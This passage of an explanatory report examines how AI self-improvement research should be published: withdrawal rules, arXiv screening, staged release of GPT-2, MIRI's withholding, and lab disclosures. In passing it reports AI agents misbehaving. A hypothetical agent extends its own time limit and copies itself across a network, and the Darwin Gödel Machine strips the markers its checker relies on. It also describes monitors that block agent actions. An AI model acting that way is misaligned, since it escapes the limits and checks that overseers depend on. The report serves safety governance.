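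| NeurIPS 2026, after rejection | Choose whether to publish the paper | Nothing, unless they opt in within two weeks |
| OSF | Withdraw the preprint | Title, authors and any reason given |
| SSRN | Make the paper inactive | Nothing |

Suppose the invented university team whose agent tried to extend its own time limit submits its paper to ICLR 2027 without posting a preprint. In early October, the team discovers that the agent also copies itself to other machines on the network when it has no outer limit. Withdrawing the paper would immediately make it public, with the team members' names on it. The team could instead keep the paper under review and cut the risky details after the reviews come out. But ICLR compares each revision with the original submission and would mark the deleted passage, and the original would remain on OpenReview.

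ICLR makes code public if authors upload it as supplementary material or link to it in the paper. Once the discussion forums open, authors can also post a link that only the reviewers and area chairs can see. A team that was unsure about releasing its harness could leave the code out of the submission, share it through the private link, and take it down if it found a problem.

At NeurIPS, the same team would have a real chance of keeping the method private. Authors can withdraw at any point during review, reviewers must keep submissions and code confidential, and a rejected paper stays private unless its authors choose to make it public. But these rules help only authors who have not posted a preprint, which NeurIPS allows at any time.

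Once a paper is public, a warning may be more useful than a withdrawal. An author can post a new version on arXiv that describes the problem and explains how to contain it, and readers will see that version by default. A warning would not stop someone who wanted to misuse the method, but well-meaning users, who might otherwise amplify a flaw without noticing, have good reason to read it.

Authors have more control over a code repository than over an arXiv paper, since they can delete it or make it private. But they cannot delete copies that other people have downloaded and, under an open license, may republish. Karpathy's *autoresearch* spread that way within days. Authors who are unsure about releasing a harness can publish the paper first and decide about the code later.

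### Whether arXiv should screen for hazards

Unlike most conference ethics review, a hazard check at arXiv would happen before publication. arXiv already requires peer review before it posts survey or position papers in computer science, and it could require the same for papers that worry its moderators, much as bioRxiv and medRxiv do.

arXiv relies on volunteers, and Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the growing number of submissions held for closer inspection put a major strain on them and on the staff. New screening tools take a lot of work to test and soon become outdated as AI changes and authors adapt. In a blog post criticizing the cap on submissions, Avasthi (2026) says that human moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record each month. She notes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. openRxiv says its servers have not yet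 seen a comparable surge, which makes it easier for people to screen each paper.

The volume of submissions is a weaker objection to checking only self-improvement research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey, found about 500 such papers in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly 170 a month, which is 0.4% of the submissions arXiv received in September. If an expert spent half an hour on each, the check would take about 85 hours a month, half of a full-time job. The survey surely missed some papers, and a few would take much longer to review, but arXiv could afford a check on this scale if it could find qualified people. It would also have to find the papers among 40,000 others, perhaps by asking authors when they submit whether their system can change its own code or limits.

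Authors could also post a declined paper elsewhere, such as on a personal website. When arXiv restricted surveys and position papers, the Stanford Digital Repository told Stanford's computer scientists that they could publish such papers there and get a permanent identifier immediately. A refusal by arXiv would delay a determined author by a day or so, and might make other people curious about the paper. Screening would have more effect on authors who had not thought about the hazard, since a moderator's question might persuade them to leave out a detail or hold back the code.

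Deciding what the expert should look for is harder. Screeners at bioRxiv and medRxiv have fairly concrete categories, such as changes that make a virus more transmissible. Self-improvement research has no agreed equivalent, and checking papers one at a time would miss dangers that come from combining them. arXiv could avoid case-by-case judgments by adopting a blanket rule, like the pandemic ban on computational treatment predictions. It could, for example, make every paper on self-modifying agents wait for peer review. But that would have delayed by many months the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, which gives a useful account of an agent that cheated. It would also do little to keep dangerous papers private, since ICLR makes submissions public whether or not it accepts them.

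On present evidence, these problems outweigh the benefits of a general hazard check at arXiv. A narrower change would be to let authors request removal of the full text of a paper they had come to consider dangerous, leaving the title and a short notice as OSF does. arXiv would have to examine each request, because an author might claim a hazard to hide an embarrassing mistake. The workload would probably be light. Rao and colleagues collected about a third as many withdrawn papers as arXiv received submissions in September 2026, and hazards probably prompted few of those withdrawals. Removal would work best in the first hours after a paper was announced, before many people had downloaded it, so arXiv would need someone who could act on a request the same day.

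## Staged release and withholding, from GPT-2 to self-improvement methods

Authors cannot take back a preprint once arXiv has announced it, so they have to decide beforehand how much to put in it. In a staged release, they publish a work in parts, with the riskier parts later or never. Withholding means not publishing a result, or sharing it only with selected people. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, stopped publishing most of its results in 2018. A self-improvement method is harder to stage than a language model because it has no smaller versions to release first.

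### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI at first released only the smallest because it worried that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive social media posts. Larger models generally wrote better, so OpenAI planned to use what it learned from each release to decide about the next.

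| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Released with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A description of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | A dataset of text written by all four versions |
| August | 774 million | The first edition of the report by Solaiman and colleagues |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and the code for a detector |

During those nine months, OpenAI gave four research organizations early access, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain asked people to judge the credibility of news stories that GPT-2 had continued from the opening of a real New York Times article. People found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, similar to real articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking,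 credibility differed less between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million versions. Once the 774-million version was public, withholding the largest therefore protected people less than its size suggested.

OpenAI also tested ways to detect machine-written text. A simple detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model but only 74% on text from the largest, when guessing would have scored 50%. By November, a better detector had reached about 95% on the largest. Users could still make detection harder by training GPT-2 further on their own material.

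Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums for signs of misuse. They found people discussing misuse, but these people seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. The researchers acknowledged that they could not observe state-backed groups nearly as well.

Delaying the full release of GPT-2 may have deterred misuse, but the fact that there was little visible misuse doesn't show this, because the model may never have been much use to people who wanted to misuse it. The delay more clearly helped research. Before the largest model was publicly available, outside researchers studied how credible people found its text, and OpenAI built a detector for its output.

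### Replications, critics and leaks

OpenAI held back the larger models but had already described how GPT-2 worked. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated the model and intended to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy could not stop a motivated group from reproducing the rest. They had also learned little about how far other replication efforts had got, because researchers usually keep results private until their paper is ready. OpenAI therefore had to guess how much time its delay would gain.

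Many critics based their arguments on computer security. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports that Gokaslan compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that security researchers often wait before disclosing a software flaw. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he still favored publication but accepted that such models carried dangers, arguing that researchers needed access to guard against misuse.

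A team at the University of Washington designed Grover, a model that generates fake news, so that people could study the threat. At first the team published the code but sent the larger models only to researchers who asked by email. It made those models public several months later.

Staging also fails if the withheld material leaks. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before releasing the model itself, but the model leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Someone could leak a self-improvement method by describing it in a conversation.

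### MIRI's policy of not publishing by default

Three months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, MIRI adopted a much stricter policy. Nate Soares explained in MIRI's *2018 update* that the organization would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. This reversed the field's usual practice, in which researchers normally publish a result unless they have a reason to withhold it.

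Soares's main reason was that nobody could predict where a theoretical insight would lead. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation and doesn't make computers faster, so its inventors could safely share it freely. Probability theory cannot recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of systems that can. A theory of how to control advanced AI might turn out like either, and it could take years to find out which.

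The policy was also meant to help MIRI's researchers think. Some had noticed that they avoided ideas that might help others build more powerful AI. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. MIRI also wanted its researchers to spend less time explaining half-formed ideas to people who had little use for them yet.

MIRI acknowledged that withholding research had drawbacks. It expected recruiting to be harder because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations. Visitors and outside researchers would give less feedback, donors would struggle to judge the work, and keeping secrets would take effort. Delaying publication would also give others less time to build on a result, and they might waste months rediscovering it.

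MIRI's *2018 in review* (May 2019) confirmed that the policy applied to its research overall. MIRI had added three research staff since late 2017 and expected to hire more, so secrecy had not stopped recruitment. It later changed direction. A reader who welcomed the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* described the new agenda as focused on policy and outreach, work that MIRI had said in 2018 it would leave to others.

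Outsiders can't tell whether MIRI's unpublished work would have made AI safer, more powerful or neither. Withholding policies are generally hard to judge because the evidence is in the unreleased results. MIRI could also withhold work more easily than most researchers, because its donors were willing to pay for work they couldn't read. A doctoral student who withheld a thesis would not get a degree.

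### What the Partnership on AI asked of each group

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil-society groups, spent two years consulting researchers about these questions. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations, two for each of three groups.

| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Report a paper's contribution and motivation, its possible consequences and the computing power used; make discussion of consequences a normal part of research |
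| Research leaders, such as lab heads and managers | Review consequences early in a project; commend researchers who point out harms |
| Conferences and journals | Assess in peer review how well authors discuss consequences; create a separate review for risky papers |

The separate review would look for ways to publish a risky paper in some form. Reviewers could ask the authors to remove details, release the work in stages or give the code only to vetted people. The Partnership warned conferences not to rely only on the risks that authors described, since authors would then hide the serious ones.

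Early review by research leaders would be most useful for self-improvement work, because it could change a project before there was a method to leak. Reporting computing power would also help. For example, readers can use Zhang and colleagues' figure for the cost of running the Darwin Gödel Machine to estimate who could afford to copy it.

The Partnership also suggested that authors write about consequences in proportion to their contribution, so those who had made a small advance could cite someone else's discussion. This advice suits self-improvement badly, because if the danger comes from combining many small advances, nearly every team could cite someone else's discussion. The Partnership recognized that a small improvement might push a technology past a tipping point, and it left such cases to the separate review.

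In a submission to the Partnership on AI, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) proposed panels of outside experts to help with publication decisions, and a record of papers that venues rejected as too risky. If the record were public, cautious teams could see what earlier reviewers had objected to, but it would need careful wording to avoid serving as a guide to hazardous methods.

### Attackers, defenders and careless users

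Shevlane and Dafoe suggest deciding whether to publish a result by asking whether it would be more useful to people who want to cause harm or to people trying to prevent it.

Publication gives attackers little help if they would have found the result anyway, or if they lack the skill and equipment to use it. It gives the most help to attackers who can apply an idea but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone." Publication helps defenders if they did not already know about the problem and a remedy exists that they can spread easily.

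Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers, because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks and computers install it automatically. Other discoveries are harder to defend against. In 2003, a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. A blueprint for a centrifuge that enriches uranium helps someone build a bomb but does not help anyone defend against one.

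Shevlane and Dafoe think AI research resembles software flaws less than AI researchers assume, because misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals once used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, and accept that the other benefits of publishing may outweigh this harm.

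Self-improvement fits this framework awkwardly, since the person who causes the harm may be a well-meaning developer. Shevlane and Dafoe deal with accidents in an appendix, where they replace the attacker with someone who uses the technology carelessly. If the danger comes from a defect in the technology, the remedy also changes, because researchers can repair the defect and could delay publication until they have done so.

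Under that version of the framework, different parts of a self-improvement paper call for different publication decisions. Suppose a team learns that its agent removes the markers that a checking program depends on, as happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Other developers can move their own markers out of the agent's reach in an afternoon. The problem resembles a software flaw with an easy fix, so the case for publishing it promptly is strong.

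A method that makes the whole self-improvement loop twice as fast, by contrast, has no defect to repair, and overseers would have to keep up with a faster process. They might use the same method to speed up safety research, but they would first have to adapt it to problems that are harder to score than a coding test. Companies slightly behind the leaders would probably gain most, because they have plenty of computing power and are under pressure to catch up. That pressure also gives them a reason to be careless.

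The framework leaves out competition of this kind because Shevlane and Dafoe exclude what they call structural risks, such as instability caused by the spread of a technology. If the main worry is that companies will race each other into self-improvement, an author would have to weigh that separately.

### What a team can release when the product is an idea

GPT-2 came in several sizes, so people could test the smaller models for clues about the larger ones. An idea can't be scaled down this way, but authors can release parts of a paper separately. Shevlane and Dafoe list insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained models and easy-to-use tools. For a self-improvement method, the stages might be as follows.

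| Stage | What readers gain | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Knowledge that the approach works, what it costs and how the agent misbehaved | Any way to check the claim |
| Method | Enough to build their own version | Proof that the original behaved as described |
| Code | A working harness | The instructions that made the agent effective |
| Prompts | Those instructions | A record of what the agent did |
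| Logs | Evidence of the agent's behavior | Little of importance |

The hypothetical university team whose agent tried to extend its own time limit could first publish a short paper covering that attempt, the benchmark scores, the cost and the sandbox, but not how the agent chose its edits. The team would publish the method later, and would release the harness only after an outside group had tested it with a stronger model.

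Rivals learn even from the first stage that the approach works and is worth their time, which may be the most valuable thing they could learn. The short paper might also have trouble in peer review, because reviewers cannot judge the evidence for a method they haven't seen, and NeurIPS expects enough detail for others to reproduce the main results.

Holding back only the code protects less than it used to. Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that code mattered most to less capable users, because experts could rebuild it from the paper. AI agents can now do much of that rebuilding for non-experts. Anthropic reports that METR, an evaluator, found that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. If a competent programmer could write a harness in two days, publishing its method is now almost equivalent to publishing its code.

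A team could show an agent's logs to a few outside reviewers at the start of a staged release and publish them at the end. The logs can reveal the method, since the agent's most successful edits are themselves the improvements, but they are also the best evidence of whether it misbehaved. Similarly, during the staged release of GPT-2, selected partners studied the larger versions before the public could.

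The team should also decide in advance what condition will end the delay, such as the completion of an outside test. Without one, a temporary delay can easily become permanent. OpenAI's nine-month staged release of GPT-2 was useful because people ran experiments during it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that staged releases have no standard timetable and that serious research on social effects can take weeks, months or years.

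### How much time withholding buys

How long a method stays private depends on how soon somebody else finds and publishes it. A simple calculation shows what matters most, though its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the rates of rediscovery and publication for self-improvement research.

Suppose *n* other groups could find the method, each with a constant chance of doing so, at a rate of λ discoveries a year. If the groups work independently and publish at once, their rates add up, and the expected delay from withholding is

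T = 1 / (n × λ)

With ten groups and a rate of 0.2 a year, T is 1 / (10 × 0.2), or half a year on average. There is about a 15% chance that someone publishes within the first month and a 14% chance that nobody has after a year.

| Illustrative assumption | Expected delay |
|---|---|
| 10 groups, each at 0.2 a year | 6 months |
| 3 groups, each at 0.2 | 20 months |
| 50 groups, each at 0.2 | 5 weeks |
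| 10 groups, each at 0.05 | 2 years |
| 10 groups at 0.2, after an announcement doubles their rate | 3 months |
| 10 groups at 0.2, of which 8 would also withhold | 2.5 years |

Withholding a method therefore delays its rediscovery briefly if many researchers work on the subject, and much longer if few do. An obvious improvement to a popular harness would probably be rediscovered quickly. The fifth row shows the effect of publishing the result before the method. If news of the result makes everyone else search twice as hard, the method stays secret for half as long after that.

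The groups probably aren't independent, because they read the same papers and use the same models. In an extreme case, ten groups might think so alike that they formed three clusters, with all the groups in a cluster finding the method at the same time. The delay would then be 20 months, the same as for three independent groups.

More realistically, the groups' chances are linked, because the method is either easy or hard for all of them. If the two cases are equally likely, and each group's rate is 0.35 in the easy case and 0.05 in the hard one, the average rate is still 0.2. The expected delay is 3.4 months in the easy case and 24 months in the hard one, for an average of almost 14 months. This appears at first to more than double the value of withholding.

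But the team deciding whether to withhold has just found the method, which is evidence that the method is easy to find. If the team resembles the others, it was seven times as likely to find an easy method as a hard one, so the odds are now seven to one that the method is easy. Weighting the two delays by these odds brings the average back to six months, with an even chance that someone else publishes in under three. The lack of a rival paper so far is some evidence that the method is hard. Still, a team that found its method soon after a new model came out should assume that other users of the model will soon find it too.

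Shevlane and Dafoe argue that authors should ask which choice they would want the whole field to make, and disregard the common excuse that withholding is pointless because another group will publish soon anyway. The last row of the table bears on this excuse. In the example, one cautious team delays publication by six months, but a norm that eight of the ten other groups also followed would delay it by two and a half years.

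Those eight groups would keep doing research, however. Over two and a half years, each would have about a 39% chance of finding the method, so on average three of them would find it and could use it in private. A norm against publishing therefore delays general access to a method much more than it delays access for a few well-equipped laboratories.

### Demands for companies to publish more

The few laboratories that matter most are already secretive about self-improvement. Perrigo (2026) writes in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic warn of the dangers of self-improving AI while working to build it. Much of the recent debate is therefore about getting companies to disclose more.

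Anthropic has argued that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. In September 2026, it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

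*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's results by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. It did none of the measured work entirely alone. To get the figure, Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate copy of Claude rate how automated they were.

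A monitor that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in every 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions agents made in August. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and the 50 or so most serious go to human reviewers.

These figures were disclosed without the methods behind them. They would help a government measure how fast research was becoming automated, but a competitor could not use them to automate its own. The same format would suit sandboxing disclosures, which academic papers lack, since an author can report how often an agent tried to exceed its limits without explaining how to build it.

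Outsiders have to trust these numbers because Anthropic's own model, Claude, rated the company's work, and readers cannot check whether it rated itself too highly. Anthropic plans to address this by embedding evaluators from several independent organizations and giving them access to internal systems and data similar to what its own risk-assessment staff have.

An outside assessment by METR in November 2026 showed how hard it is to verify such figures without revealing methods. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI help with coding accounted for 80% of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence because it might help other companies develop similar techniques. Anthropic had commissioned METR's report and was about to sell shares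 to the public.

The offense-defense argument can justify the redaction, because other leading companies are the groups that could use the techniques. But a company protecting a commercial advantage would make the same redaction, and the Partnership on AI had warned in 2021 that outsiders would struggle to distinguish the two motives. METR did see the evidence, so someone outside the company could judge whether it supported the conclusion.

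Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, a November 2026 post, proposes closing the gap between what companies have and what the public can use by having companies use only publicly released models for their internal AI research. Brinton calculates from a chart in METR's report that Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one on a capability index between late February and late September. Under this rule, outsiders could examine the models used to build their successors. But a company could comply by releasing a dangerous model sooner, and outsiders still would not see the harness or methods it used with the model.

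Tomašev and colleagues favor structured access through a monitored connection, which lies between publishing and withholding. This suits a finished research agent that runs on its developers' servers better than it suits an idea, because a visiting researcher who understands how the agent works keeps that knowledge after the visit.

These proposals conflict less than they seem to. The public could learn how much research AI performs, how often agents misbehave and which measures contain them, while only a few inspectors see the methods. The proposals still conflict when the inspectors disagree with the company, because the inspectors could not publish the evidence that would settle the dispute.

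### Who loses from withholding, and who would decide

Withholding concentrates knowledge in the leading companies. If university researchers kept their methods private while companies carried on using theirs, the leading companies would lose little and everyone else would fall further behind. A norm that covered only papers would have this effect on self-improvement research, because papers are the main product of universities but a minor one for companies. Solaiman and colleagues raised a similar concern about sharing models privately, which they said should not unduly harm researchers with limited computing power.

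Withholding methods would also make outside scrutiny harder. Critics corrected the account of the AI Scientist's time limits by reading the released code. With a results-only paper, they would have had only the announcement to rely on. Shevlane and Dafoe, despite their doubts about publication, point out that openness lets outsiders see which projects laboratories are pursuing and hold them to account. A team could reduce this loss by publishing its failures in full and withholding only the method, but readers often need the method to understand a failure.

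Nobody has both the authority and the knowledge to decide which methods to hold back. Authors understand their work best but benefit from publishing it. Companies have commercial reasons for both secrecy and publicity. Conferences usually act too late, after the preprint is public.

The Partnership on AI encouraged the field to consider an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which has advised on the publication of sensitive biology papers. It also noted limits to this approach, including that the board belongs to one country. In one dispute, the board recommended cutting parts of some research but reversed itself after seeing a revised manuscript, so it is unknown whether the original advice would have been followed.

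A review body for AI research would also need criteria. The Partnership on AI suggested risk levels like those used for biology laboratories, with closer scrutiny for techniques that make an activity vastly more scalable. Almost any paper on automating AI research describes such a technique, so the body would need narrower criteria. It could ask, for example, whether the method lets an agent train its own model or alter its evaluator.

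*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a more modest, neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access to a model. Auditors could then share unflattering results without fearing that a company would cut off their access. For a self-improvement method, the board could choose which outside group tests the harness before release, while the authors would decide whether to publish. The board would depend on authors voluntarily submitting their work before they posted it, and each month they waited would increase the risk that someone else published first.
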